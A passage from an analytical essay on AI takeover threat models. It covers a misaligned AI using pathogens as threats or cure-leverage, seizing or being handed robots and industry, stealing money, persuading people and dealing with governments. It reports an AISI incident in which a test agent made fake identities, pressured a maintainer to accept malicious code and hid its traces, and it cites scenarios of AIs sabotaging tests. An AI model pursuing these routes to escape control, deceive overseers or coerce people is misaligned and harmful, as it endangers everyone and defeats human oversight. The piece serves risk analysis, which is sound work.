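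He is less sure how it would end. He has not worked out how quickly an AI could get enough robots, how many of those robots people would destroy once they were dying and suspected an AI, or how much military force the AI would need to deal with survivors.

A calculation shows why the last two matter. Suppose the AI has 100,000 robots, 2 per cent wear out each month, and the robots can build replacements equal to 3 per cent of their number each month. The population then grows by 1 per cent a month, to about 182,000 after five years. If survivors destroy another 2 per cent each month, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a month, to about 55,000 after five years. A few thousand determined people with explosives might be able to do that much damage, particularly if they attacked the factories that make spare parts, so the AI would need guards.

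The AI could reduce the number of robots it needed by using human workers, and Greenblatt mentions both loyal followers and enslaved people. But it would have to protect these workers from the disease and keep them working after nearly everyone they knew had died. Some would presumably turn against the AI, and those working in power stations could sabotage them.

The AI gets its robots more easily in Greenblatt's robot coup, because governments build them and hand them over. In the biological scenario, the AI has to obtain its own robots and hide their purpose. That is a large undertaking before the attack begins, and the robots would be visible, so any government that became suspicious could bomb them. The AI doesn't need an army to release the pathogen, but it may well need one before and after.

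### Threatening governments

An AI might gain more by threatening to release a pathogen than by releasing it. In the Patel interview, Shulman says that an AI with a biological weapon able to kill most of humanity would be "playing at the level of the superpowers" in mutually assured destruction. Governments that found it misbehaving would want to destroy its server farms, but they would have to decide whether to do so if the AI had shown that it could kill most of their citizens in return.

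Patel objects that a government might rather lose most of its population than lose everything to an AI that plainly intends to take over. Shulman replies that leaders at the time would see a choice between certain death now and an uncertain future in which the AI might keep its promises or humans might catch up with it. Many people would take the second option, and it is not obvious that they would be wrong. While they waited, the AI could build robots and power plants until it could survive without humans.

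Such an AI still has the servers it started with, and for now nobody dares to attack them. Shulman says the threat alone is not enough to take over everything, but it could deter people from using many countermeasures.

The threat is also better suited to stopping people than to making them do things. If a government is about to destroy the AI anyway, the AI loses little by retaliating, so a threat to retaliate is believable, provided that hidden copies or human helpers could carry it out after the servers were gone. The threat is less believable when the AI uses it to demand that a country build it a robot factory. Until the AI has its own industry, releasing the pathogen would destroy the AI too, because it would kill the people who supply its electricity. The country might reasonably refuse, or agree and then work very slowly.

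Terror sometimes makes a country surrender, but the attacker still needs people to enforce the surrender. In May 1940 the Dutch army capitulated after German bombers killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam and Germany threatened to bomb Utrecht. German troops already in the country could then move into the ministries, take over the police and arrest anyone who organised resistance. An AI with only a pathogen would have no one to do these things, even if a country surrendered to it.

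A threat also has to deter everyone who could attack. Suppose five governments could each destroy the servers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being too frightened to try. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Some might not believe the weapon exists, and the AI would find it hard to convince them without giving them something to study and prepare for. As a demonstration, Patel suggests a harmless agent that turns everybody blue. Air defences and armed guards would help the AI because they can stop an attacker who is not afraid.

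### Offering a cure

Shulman describes another use, in which the AI develops a treatment for a disease and then releases the disease, which will kill people soon but not immediately. People who surrender to the AI get the treatment and everyone else dies. Because this would happen in plain view, he thinks large numbers of people might surrender themselves or their states.

Unlike killing or threatening people, this would give an AI living people who do what it says. They could run the power stations and repair the robots. If whole states surrendered, the AI might also gain their police and armed forces. It could then have an army of human soldiers even if no country had automated its forces, which is probably the best reply to the view that keeping humans in the armed forces would prevent a takeover. The soldiers could refuse orders, but their children might then go untreated.

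The AI would find this control hard to maintain, because a patient who has recovered no longer needs the treatment. It would have to keep people dependent on further doses or keep threatening them with new diseases. It would also have to make and deliver the treatment in large quantities, which takes factories, lorries and many people, who could steal it. If a nurse smuggled out a few doses and a laboratory in a country that had not surrendered learned to copy them, the AI's hold over everybody else would weaken quickly.

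Occupying armies routinely deal with problems of this kind by guarding warehouses, searching vehicles and punishing disobedience. An AI could order its new human soldiers to do the same. But these soldiers would be unusually resentful because the AI had poisoned them, and each would know that most of the others were too. Their obedience would depend on nobody finding a cure that the AI did not control. Robot soldiers would not need a cure, so the discovery of one would not lead them to desert.

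### Which of an army's jobs a pathogen could do

Armies kill people and deter attacks, and a sufficiently bad pathogen could do both, perhaps better than any army. Armies also guard places, intercept attackers and make people obey day after day. A pathogen is little use for any of this, and an AI that wanted to keep the power it had taken would need to do most of it.

In the earlier invented example of an opening followed by countermeasures, the AI had a 0.5 chance of an opening, and an army raised its chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.6, which added 0.20 to its chance of takeover. If the AI also had a pathogen, and the threat alone frightened nearly everyone into holding back, its chance of survival might rise to 0.5 without an army. An army that then raised it to 0.6 would add only 0.05 to the chance of takeover, so the sceptics would be close to right.

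But perhaps the threat only delays the response, and the AI still has to defend its factories later. The pathogen alone might then raise survival only to 0.3, and the pathogen and army together to 0.8. In that case the army adds 0.25, more than it added without the pathogen. This second case seems likelier for an AI near human level. Shulman thinks the threat is insufficient on its own, and Greenblatt's story depends on an industrial base that somebody has to protect. The first case fits an AI capable enough to build its industry very quickly, while governments were still arguing about whether to believe it.

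Automation also affects the biological route because robots do not fall ill. An ordinary army would lose soldiers to a pandemic, and an AI might count on this. If machines had replaced the soldiers, the army would remain intact, and its effect would depend on who controlled it. A misaligned AI could use the robots to guard its power stations and hunt for survivors, which are the jobs that Greenblatt is unsure it could manage. But if the robots reliably obeyed humans, their operators could stay safely indoors and use them to cut the power to the AI's data centres.

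## Civilian robots and industry, seized or handed over

If no government builds a robot army, an AI might still be able to use civilian robots. Shulman told Patel that AIs could control an automated industry even if nobody created a formal military, because "it's all AI operated anyway". An AI with enough factories could make weapons, and some of the machines might be useful in a fight without modification.

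Running industry does not by itself give an AI hard power, because the police could still walk into a car plant that it runs. To gain that power, the AI would have to control the machines, arm them, keep them supplied and repaired, and survive people's attempts to stop it in the meantime.

### From factories to force

Control may be the easiest part, because a few companies make most of the world's humanoid robots. The Chinese makers AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech accounted for about 75 per cent of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). If these companies update their robots over the Internet, an AI that broke into all three companies' update systems could reach most of the new machines. In Shulman's main scenario, it would not have to break in, because AIs would have designed the robots' software.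 Older factory robots would be harder to take over all at once, since they come from many makers and some have no outside connection.

A hijacked humanoid might not do much by itself. The International Federation of Robotics press release *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) says that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often require a human to operate the robot remotely. An AI could replace the operator, but cutting the connection would then stop the robot. Robots that carried their own AI would not have this weakness. Shulman thinks developers could distil a large model into smaller ones for such purposes, because a program that controls military equipment doesn't need most of a general model's knowledge.

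Arming the robots is harder. A robot that can pick medicines off a pharmacy shelf could perhaps learn to fire a rifle, and a crowd of armed robots might hold a building against the police. They would not last long against tanks, artillery and aircraft, so an AI that expected to fight an army would need heavier weapons. Civilian industry can make these, but it takes time. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach the plant's peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944. An AI might move faster if it had already prepared the designs. But a tractor factory that started producing artillery would attract attention, unless the government believed it had ordered the guns.

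An AI that ran the civilian economy could supply its forces more easily. Armies need many people to move fuel, repair vehicles and keep track of stores, and an automated economy would already have machines doing this work. IFR reports sales of 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, almost half of all professional service robots sold. A robot that moves crates around a warehouse can move crates of ammunition without modification.

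Meanwhile the AI has to survive, which is hardest at the start. Shulman says that large server farms are easy to identify and vulnerable to attack, and a very large model could not move to a gaming computer. In his example, the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) take up 80 terabytes, while a leading chip of the time had 80 or 160 gigabytes of fast memory. Holding the model would take 1,000 of the 80-gigabyte chips. Smaller models distilled from it could run on scattered chips and keep some robots going after the server farms were gone, but they would lack many of the large model's abilities.

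Shulman therefore expects an early takeover to begin in secret if possible. Secrecy would also keep the AI supplied. People who discovered it early could cut it off from the long supply chains that produce its chips and machines, but if they suspected nothing, they would keep those supply chains running and use them to build the automated industry the AI needed.

### Robots as soldiers and as workers

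Robots could help an AI fight, and could keep it running if no people were left to do so. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an AI without robots could kill everybody, but it would destroy itself too. It could also rule the world by enslaving people. Only an AI that wants to rule a world without humans needs robots that can replace them.

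A machine good at fighting may be bad at this other work. A swarm of small drones could kill a lot of people but could not replace a burnt-out transformer. The post expects an AI to use humanoid robots mainly to operate machinery designed for humans, and drones as weapons. An AI might therefore have enough robots to win a battle long before it had enough to stop depending on people, or the other way around.

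The post's scenario starts with an AI secretly taking over one country through human allies. The AI then builds an industrial base there, much of it underground to avoid discovery, with robots making more robots. It attacks the rest of the world only after it has this base, along with autonomous robots and hidden data centres that could survive retaliation. The post suggests construction might take around a year, with chip factories the main difficulty, but it also says this industry must grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy.

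These two estimates are hard to reconcile. If the AI started with industry a thousandth the size of the world economy, it would need about ten doublings to match that economy. Doing so in a year would take one doubling every five weeks. At one doubling a year, it would take ten years, and people would probably notice. The post may overstate the size required, since an economy without people does not have to feed, clothe or house them. Even so, an industry a hundredth the size of the world economy would be hard to hide underground.

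The AI could manage with much less if it had a "seed", Shulman's term for equipment that can rebuild industry from scratch. He compares it to a future 3D printer, less efficient than today's specialised factories but flexible enough to make parts faster than it loses them to decay. With present technology, a seed would have to be very large. Shulman also mentions engineered organisms that could do physical work and reproduce quickly. If they were feasible, they would make the AI's task easier still. He prefers to emphasise scenarios that require less new technology, because people are more doubtful that new inventions would work.

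### How many robots there are

Factories were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). This was 9 per cent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China. IFR expects installations to rise to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

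Humanoids are far less common, and estimates of their number vary. For 2025, the consultancy Omdia estimates that about 13,000 were shipped worldwide (Xinhua, *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025*, 2026). IFR counts about 7,000, but includes only those taller than 140 centimetres and intended for commercial or professional work. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global puts shipments at 19,100 (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026), while an industry body reports more than 40,000 from China alone (Liao, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026).

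Part of the trouble is that there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. Unitree, which makes robots with legs, has complained for months that AgiBot also counts robots with wheels, according to *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026). AgiBot claims to have produced 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

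The world's armed forces have roughly 20 million people on active duty. Omdia counts 13,000 humanoids for 2025, and Counterpoint counts 38,000 for the first nine months of 2026. Together that makes 51,000, or one for about every 390 soldiers. Humanoids would have to double in number 8.6 times to match soldiers, which would take nearly nine years at one doubling a year. If the true number of humanoids is twice as high, they would match soldiers one year sooner, so the disagreement about counting matters much less than the future growth rate.

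Shipments have recently grown much faster than this. Smart Analytics Global's figure for the first half of 2026 is nearly four times the 5,100 it counted a year earlier. At that rate, there would be as many humanoids as soldiers in less than five years. But the firm expects growth to slow, with shipments of around 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030. If growth is steady between those years, makers would ship about 1.1 million humanoids from 2026 through 2030. That is slightly less than the number of active-duty American troops, and it would have to double four more times to match the number of soldiers worldwide.

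The number of industrial robots has to double only twice to reach 20 million, but at 9 per cent growth a year that would take about 16 years. Most industrial robots also stay in one place, so a factory welding arm could help build an army but could not be deployed as part of one.

Counting robots can therefore be misleading. IFR says companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, more than the number of soldiers in the world, but most were for household use, and machines such as robot vacuum cleaners would be of little use against an army. On the other hand, an AI might not need one robot per soldier if its robots fought better, or if most human troops were too far away to intervene.

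Most of today's humanoid robots would also be of little use to an AI attempting a takeover. Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 puts 33.6 per cent in entertainment, 27 per cent in research and the production of training data, and 19 per cent in guiding visitors. Only 12.8 per cent went to manufacturing and 4.9 per cent to logistics. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses together at more than 70 per cent, but that figure may well include robots that greet customers. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026, where their jobs include demonstrating the tea ceremony.

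### Whether industry could explode

If robots could build more robots, past robot sales would be a poor guide to future growth. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes how this might happen. At first, AIs direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, perhaps doubling about once a year with existing physical technology. Much later, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

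Doubling every year is very fast for an economy, but an AI planning a takeover would have to hide its plan for years. If it started with a million capable robots, it would need a little over four years to reach 20 million. While the plan stayed hidden, governments and companies would probably help, because every doubling would make them richer. If people discovered the plan at the end of the second year, the AI would have about 4 million robots, in factories at known locations. Shulman's robot army, built perhaps in months, requires faster doubling or a much larger starting industry.

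Today's slow growth in robot numbers is good evidence that robots able to do most manual jobs do not yet exist, but weak evidence against an explosion in numbers if they did. Industrial robots increased by 9 per cent in 2025, and IFR expects installations to keep growing at a similar pace. These figures depend on how many robots companies want at current prices and abilities. IFR says that safety standards, training and maintenance costs, and the lack of a strong business case hold humanoids back. A robot that could do most manual jobs would have an excellent business case.

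A better objection is that robots can replicate only as fast as the scarcest essential part is supplied. Suppose robots can make everything in a new robot except its chips, and chip factories can supply 2 million robots a year. The robot population can double every year while it is small, but once there are 20 million robots, it can grow by at most 10 per cent a year, close to the rate at which industrial robots are increasing now. Robots could build more chip factories, but these need extremely specialised machines, whose makers rely on other specialised machines. Shulman acknowledges the huge supply chains behind semiconductors, and the post on robotic infrastructure treats chips as the main difficulty.

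Those who expect explosive industrial growth can reply that AIs would redesign robots to need fewer scarce parts and direct money and engineers to whatever was holding up production. This might well work, but each round would take time, and people would be supplying some of the parts throughout. For a takeover, the last few parts that only humans can make matter more than the average speed of growth, because a robot industry that is 95 per cent self-sufficient may be rich enough to support the conquest of a country and still stop working a few years after its human suppliers do.

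### Handing industry over

An AI doesn't have to seize machines that people give it. In the handover story that Greenblatt told 80,000 Hours, misaligned AIs do good work and wait, acting openly only if humans become an obstacle. Humans might never become one, in which case the AIs could send out space probes for their own purposes while people on Earth enjoyed new cures for disease and suspected nothing. This would still be a takeover, although Greenblatt notes that life on Earth might be great.

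*Takeover Not Required*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that gives one author's view, argues that people would hand so much over because companies connect the best available AI to whatever makes money or saves lives. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from its subsidiary DeepMind to cool its servers with 40 per cent less energy. Any system strong enough to threaten humanity would probably be the best available at a wide range of tasks, so it would already be running much of the economy.

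Careful users might try to keep control by checking what the AI does. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One employs a team to understand every recommendation before acting on it, while the other just follows the advice. If the AI is better than human traders, the second firm makes far more trades and far more money. The essay predicts the same in other fields, with anyone who insists on understanding the AI losing to competitors who don't.

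Day trading suits this argument unusually well, because speed is worth a lot and a bad decision soon shows up as a loss. A utility company that let an AI run a nuclear reactor unsupervised would save a few salaries but risk a disaster, and its regulator may forbid it. Companies will probably hand over trading and software long before reactors. But an AI might not need direct control of the reactors if it already controlled the companies that made their spare parts and scheduled their maintenance.

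*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even without an AI that plans to take it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, companies can more easily ignore their staff, and governments their citizens. Each step might be legal and popular, but losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, a company that no longer needs workers has more money to spend on lobbying, and people who no longer earn wages have less to spend on opposing it.

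If this process ends in a takeover by AIs, the takeover may not have a specific date. Military automation plays a different role here than in a robot coup. By replacing soldiers, it removes one of the oldest reasons for rulers to keep ordinary people on their side.

### Whether an obedient army could take power back

Suppose AIs run the economy but the army is still made up of human soldiers who obey a human government. It seems the government could order the soldiers to occupy the data centres and switch the AIs off. This would work only if the government knew something was wrong and was willing to give the order, and if the country could function afterwards.

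In Greenblatt's story, the government does not know that anything is wrong, because the AIs have sabotaged its tests and the country is prospering. Soldiers cannot correct the mistake because nobody has noticed it, and troops who investigated for themselves would not notice it either.

Even a government that had suspicions might not act on them. MIRI's essay calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, because it is physically possible but people will not agree to do it. MIRI expects AI to become as hard to do without as electricity. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes in his honour, but critics objected to the cost and the danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The 2003 blackout in New York and much of the surrounding region affected some 50 million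 people and may have killed as many as 90, and the Texas power failure of 2021 killed about 700. Similarly, if a hospital saves 200 people a week with AI and only 100 without it, removing the AI would lead to 100 more deaths each week.

A rough calculation suggests that a government should switch off AI anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that switching it off would kill 1 per cent of the population, and that a hostile AI would eventually kill everyone. Counting only deaths, switching it off is worthwhile if the chance that the AI is hostile is more than 1 per cent. The greater difficulty is political, because the deaths from switching it off would be certain and would happen this year, on the orders of a named minister, while experts argued about whether the chance was 1 per cent or one in a million.

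The essay may be too pessimistic about politics. In the spring of 2020, governments in most of the world closed schools and many businesses within a few weeks because of a new disease. They did so at enormous cost and despite many people's objections, though their timing and measures varied. They could point to full hospitals in northern Italy. Governments would have much less to point to if an AI had caused no visible harm, but they might react comparably if one were caught trying to seize a power station.

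Soldiers ordered to seize a data centre can capture it, but they cannot do the work the AI was doing there. If the AI has been running the electricity grid for two years, the engineers it replaced are still around and can probably take over again, though badly at first. After twenty years, many will have retired, and the grid may have changed so much that nobody understands it. The army might also run out of fuel and spare parts after a month and need more from factories that only the AI could run.

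An obedient army is therefore most useful while people still know how to manage without AI. Retaking a guarded power station would require human soldiers, and running it afterwards would require human engineers. A country that kept its soldiers but lost its engineers could destroy its AI-run industry but could not run it without AI.

An AI that needed its data centres would still have to avoid provoking people who could blow them up, even if doing so would ruin those people too. In Greenblatt's story, this could make the AIs keep behaving well for longer, perhaps for as long as humans controlled the army. It could also make them act sooner, because he thinks AIs might take more decisive action if humans became an obstacle early. An AI would be more likely to wait if it expected the government to automate the army soon.

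It also matters which humans the army obeys. In a gradual disempowerment, ministers might depend on AI-run companies for nearly all their revenue and on AI advisers for nearly all their information. They would then have little reason to order the army to take power back, and generals who obeyed them would do nothing. If the public demanded that the army act and the ministers refused, the army could return power to the public only by disobeying the government. Robots built to obey their commanders would not do this, but human soldiers might, as some have in past revolutions.

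### How clean the line is between civilian and military

All of this assumes that we can tell civilian machines from military ones, which can be difficult with drones. In Ukraine, soldiers on both sides have used quadcopters sold for photography to find targets and drop grenades. Arming one may take only a simple release mechanism and somebody willing to attach it. Farm drones that carry heavy tanks of pesticide can also carry bombs of the same weight.

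Factories are a harder case, because a plant that contains no weapons can serve both civilian and military purposes. American car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and spent the rest of the war making tanks, engines and aircraft. Nuclear weapons specialists use the term latency for a similar condition, in which a country could build a bomb fairly quickly but has not done so. Japan, for instance, has tonnes of separated plutonium and plenty of good engineers, but no nuclear weapons. A country with millions of capable robots and no robot army would have similar latent military power, and so would an AI that controlled the robots.

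How much the distinction matters depends on how long the conversion takes. If an AI needed six months to turn civilian robots into a fighting force, and people noticed within one, they would have at least five months to respond. The same robots would be far more dangerous if the AI could convert them overnight with a software update and guns from a few shops. Most of today's robots would take a long time to convert. Counterpoint says that humanoids are still at the proof-of-concept stage even for ordinary factory and warehouse work, and robots still learning such work would not be much use in combat.

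The distinction between civilian and military robots will weaken as robots become more general. A welding arm does one job, so we can reasonably call it civilian. But a robot that can learn any manual job can learn a soldier's, and its maker cannot remove that ability without also making it worse at rescuing people from burning buildings or handling heavy tools. FeepingCreature's remark that civilian robots can use guns doesn't fit the robots of 2026 well, but it may fit later ones.

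Civilian machines would still lack some of what military ones have. Military vehicles have armour, and military radios can keep working when an enemy jams them. Missiles and artillery shells need explosives, which most governments control much more strictly than robots. An AI that took over civilian machines would have to get these things elsewhere, most obviously from guarded arsenals, while an AI that already ran the army's machines would have access to them.

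## Money and persuasion: getting people to act for an AI

People control access to arsenals and run the banks, laboratories and barracks that an AI might want to use. The AI could try to get them to act for it by paying them, persuading them or offering their governments a deal. None of these methods requires an automated army, but they all depend on people who might refuse, change their minds or call the police.

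### Earning and stealing

Theft is probably the quickest way for a skilled hacker to get rich. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Shulman told Patel that the country's hacking abilities are puny compared with those of the United States or China, so an AI better than any human hacker could presumably steal more. Spending the money would be harder, because most cryptocurrency ledgers are public and investigators can follow stolen coins between accounts until somebody tries to exchange them for dollars.

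AI agents have had mixed results with money so far. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that agents had found ways to take $4.6 million from simulated copies of real cryptocurrency contracts. Human thieves had already robbed the originals, so the agents were looking for flaws known to exist. By contrast, a Claude model lost money when Anthropic let it run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, partly because employees talked it into discounts. Newer models are much more capable, but in the wider world they would also meet people trying much harder to cheat them.

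Stealing $1.5 billion, as in the Bybit theft, would let an AI buy a lot of what it needs early on. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each leading AI chip, that money would rent about 57,000 chips for a year, enough to hold 57 copies of the very large model in Shulman's example. It could instead pay 30,000 people $50,000 each for a year's work.

Patel objects that the financial system is full of delays and that somebody has to appear in person to open a bank account. Shulman answers that an AI could contact people electronically and hire them, including criminals, under false pretences. A front company would make this easier. Suppose an AI hires a lawyer to set up a warehouse business for an owner who supposedly lives abroad. The lawyer opens the account, a manager signs the lease, and the staff unpack laboratory equipment and send it on to another company. None of them needs to know who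 the owner is. Many countries require banks to identify a company's real owners, which hinders such schemes, though human criminals often evade these rules.

Money goes much less far in buying hard power. The United States spends roughly $900 billion a year on its armed forces, so $1.5 billion would fund them for about 15 hours. Even the tens of billions that Shulman imagines an AI stealing would last only weeks. Arms makers also need their governments' permission to export tanks and missiles, and a customer with no country would struggle to get that permission.

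A smaller private army is possible. Vladimir Putin said in June 2023 that the Russian state had paid the fighters of the Wagner Group, a mercenary company, about 86 billion roubles in a year. That was roughly a billion dollars, which the Bybit theft could have covered. But Wagner also relied on the Russian defence ministry for shells, and its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, complained publicly when they ran short. He sent his men towards Moscow that June but called off the mutiny within about a day. An AI could pay mercenaries with stolen money, but it would still need a state to supply their ammunition and give them somewhere to train.

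Money also works badly once people know who is paying. A technician who thinks she works for a drug company will do ordinary work for ordinary wages. If she learns that her employer is an AI trying to overthrow her government, she has to ask what those wages will be worth, because she may go to prison if the AI loses, and it may have no further use for banks or for her if it wins. Money would therefore be most useful to an AI while its plans were still secret.

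### Changing opinions

People also do things they are not paid for. An AI might change their opinions, win the cooperation of one person it needs, or get people to act plainly against their own interests. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, many people agree with a charity's leaflet but do not donate.

The best evidence is about changing people's opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, either an AI or a human tried to change participants' minds about a British policy question by text, and the researchers did not tell participants which. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament and world championship debaters,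 and could win cash bonuses of £1,000. For comparison, some participants talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after talking. In the first two experiments, AI moved their views about 14 points more than the neutral conversation did, and 6 points more than the debaters did. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. The coached debaters still moved views about 4 points less than the AI did. In the third experiment, professional canvassers, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations, were 5.9 points behind the AI.

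AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information it can put into a conversation. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held AI to roughly the same length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants were very bad at telling whether their partner had made things up.

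A misaligned AI might therefore be able to win support for a bad plan without a good argument. But its advantage would probably be smaller with a minister who reads only one-page briefings, or in a committee where everyone gets five minutes to speak. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text, and they point out that people may do better in speech or face to face.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. AI and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children tried to persuade participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. That ratio is rather uncertain, because the 95 per cent range for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between AI and the canvassers is better established,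 with a range of 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, so much of AI's advantage came from larger gifts from those who gave.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. Repeated conversations might make a change of opinion last, but the experiments did not test this.

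Even a shift of 1.9 points could decide a close election if an AI talked to enough voters. Getting their attention would be difficult. The participants were paid volunteers who typically spent 14 minutes on a policy conversation, and most voters would not do that for a stranger. It would be easier for an AI that people already consulted every day. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind such systems could influence public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A misaligned model might do something similar without its developer's knowledge. But winning an election only puts a human in office, and the AI would then have to influence how that person used the police and the army.

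### Winning one person's cooperation

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of an AI trying to recruit a person. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents attempted a cybersecurity challenge. The testers had given the agents access to the open Internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total on the live Internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

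In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, software that anyone can propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

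The agent also sent people files and messages to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where Internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within about an hour and have found no evidence of real-world harm.

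This is poor evidence about what a misaligned AI would want. AISI says the agent was trying to complete its task, that it may have believed it was in a fictional scenario, and that some runs had faulty instructions suggesting no permitted solution existed. It is better evidence about the methods such an AI might use, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. Some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

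The maintainer had advantages over Hackenburg's participants. Maintainers expect some proposed changes to be bad, and this one could examine the code itself instead of relying on what strangers wrote about it. But one refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would fail. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

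An AI might not need a high success rate if many people could do the job. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to accept a parcel and take it to a laboratory without asking questions. An AI that wrote to 10,000 people would find about ten helpers. But if one person in a hundred reported the message, the police would receive about 100 reports, and the plan would depend on nobody connecting them.

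The AI is much less likely to succeed if it has to persuade particular people. A human-led coup might depend on ten officers who command the troops around the capital. If each had a 70 per cent chance of joining and their decisions were independent, the chance that all ten join would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. Persuasion therefore looks more useful for getting into a laboratory or a computer network than for taking over an army one officer at a time.

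### Getting people to act against their interests

Greenblatt doubts whether any AI could quickly get people to act wildly against their own interests, which would require a much stronger effect than either AISI or Hackenburg and colleagues observed. Participants who gave away part of a £1 bonus lost at most a pound and probably felt good about it. An officer who turned his regiment against the government would risk prison or death, as would the soldiers who followed him. A head of state who suddenly proposed to give an AI control of the country would face objections from many advisers, rivals and intelligence agencies. Neither finding shows that an AI could overcome such resistance.

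An AI might overcome this difficulty by deceiving people about their interests. Approving the code would have harmed the maintainer's project, but the agent wanted him to believe the code was harmless. Patel gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who for decades convinced conservative southern politicians that he was on their side. They were shrewd, but they promoted and funded him, thinking they were helping themselves. As president, he did the opposite of what they had expected.

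Johnson's deception took decades and depended on personal relationships. An anonymous account created last week has no such history or relationships, so an AI assistant that had given a general good advice every day for three years would be in a better position. Military integration could therefore help an AI persuade people even if humans kept every military job, because it would give the AI the long acquaintance with them that was missing from Hackenburg's experiments. How much this would help is unknown, and people who work with an assistant every day also learn its weaknesses.

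Shulman doubts that persuasion would be enough by itself. When Patel suggested that a superhuman chatbot could flood a country with propaganda and destroy its morale, Shulman replied that propaganda is not "a magic weapon" and that people strongly resist persuasion. Propaganda might tip the balance, but he sees it as one of several tools an AI would use together.

### Deals with governments

Another tool is trade. Shulman imagines misaligned AIs that control their servers and can send copies of themselves abroad. They approach a country that has fallen behind in AI and offer advanced technology in exchange for workers and sites where they can build robots and server farms under their own control. If the United States and its allies led in AI, the offer might go to North Korea, Russia or China. Shulman suggests such an AI's knowledge could be worth as much as the planet.

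Patel wonders what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army, though he accepts that the AI could pretend to be a human group, such as the Yakuza, that wanted a server farm. Shulman thinks the AIs would have plenty of arguments even if they admitted to being AIs. They could say that they never chose the governments they were supposed to obey, that they bore humanity no ill will, and that treating their partners well would require little of them. They could also give something obviously valuable right away, and point out that another country might take the deal if this one refused.

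States have made dangerous bargains of this kind before. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, so from the mid-1920s until 1933 the German military secretly trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets gained access to German technical knowledge in return. The two governments had good reason to distrust each other, and Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The bargain was still understandable, because the Soviet leaders of the 1920s were weak and isolated, and the benefits came sooner than the danger.

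Having several governments to approach also helps the AI more with offers than with threats. A threat has to frighten every government that could attack the AI, but an offer may need only one to accept. If the AI approached five governments and each independently had a 20 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one would accept is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A government that refused might warn the others. The AI could reduce that risk by approaching them one at a time, starting with those least likely to talk to its enemies.

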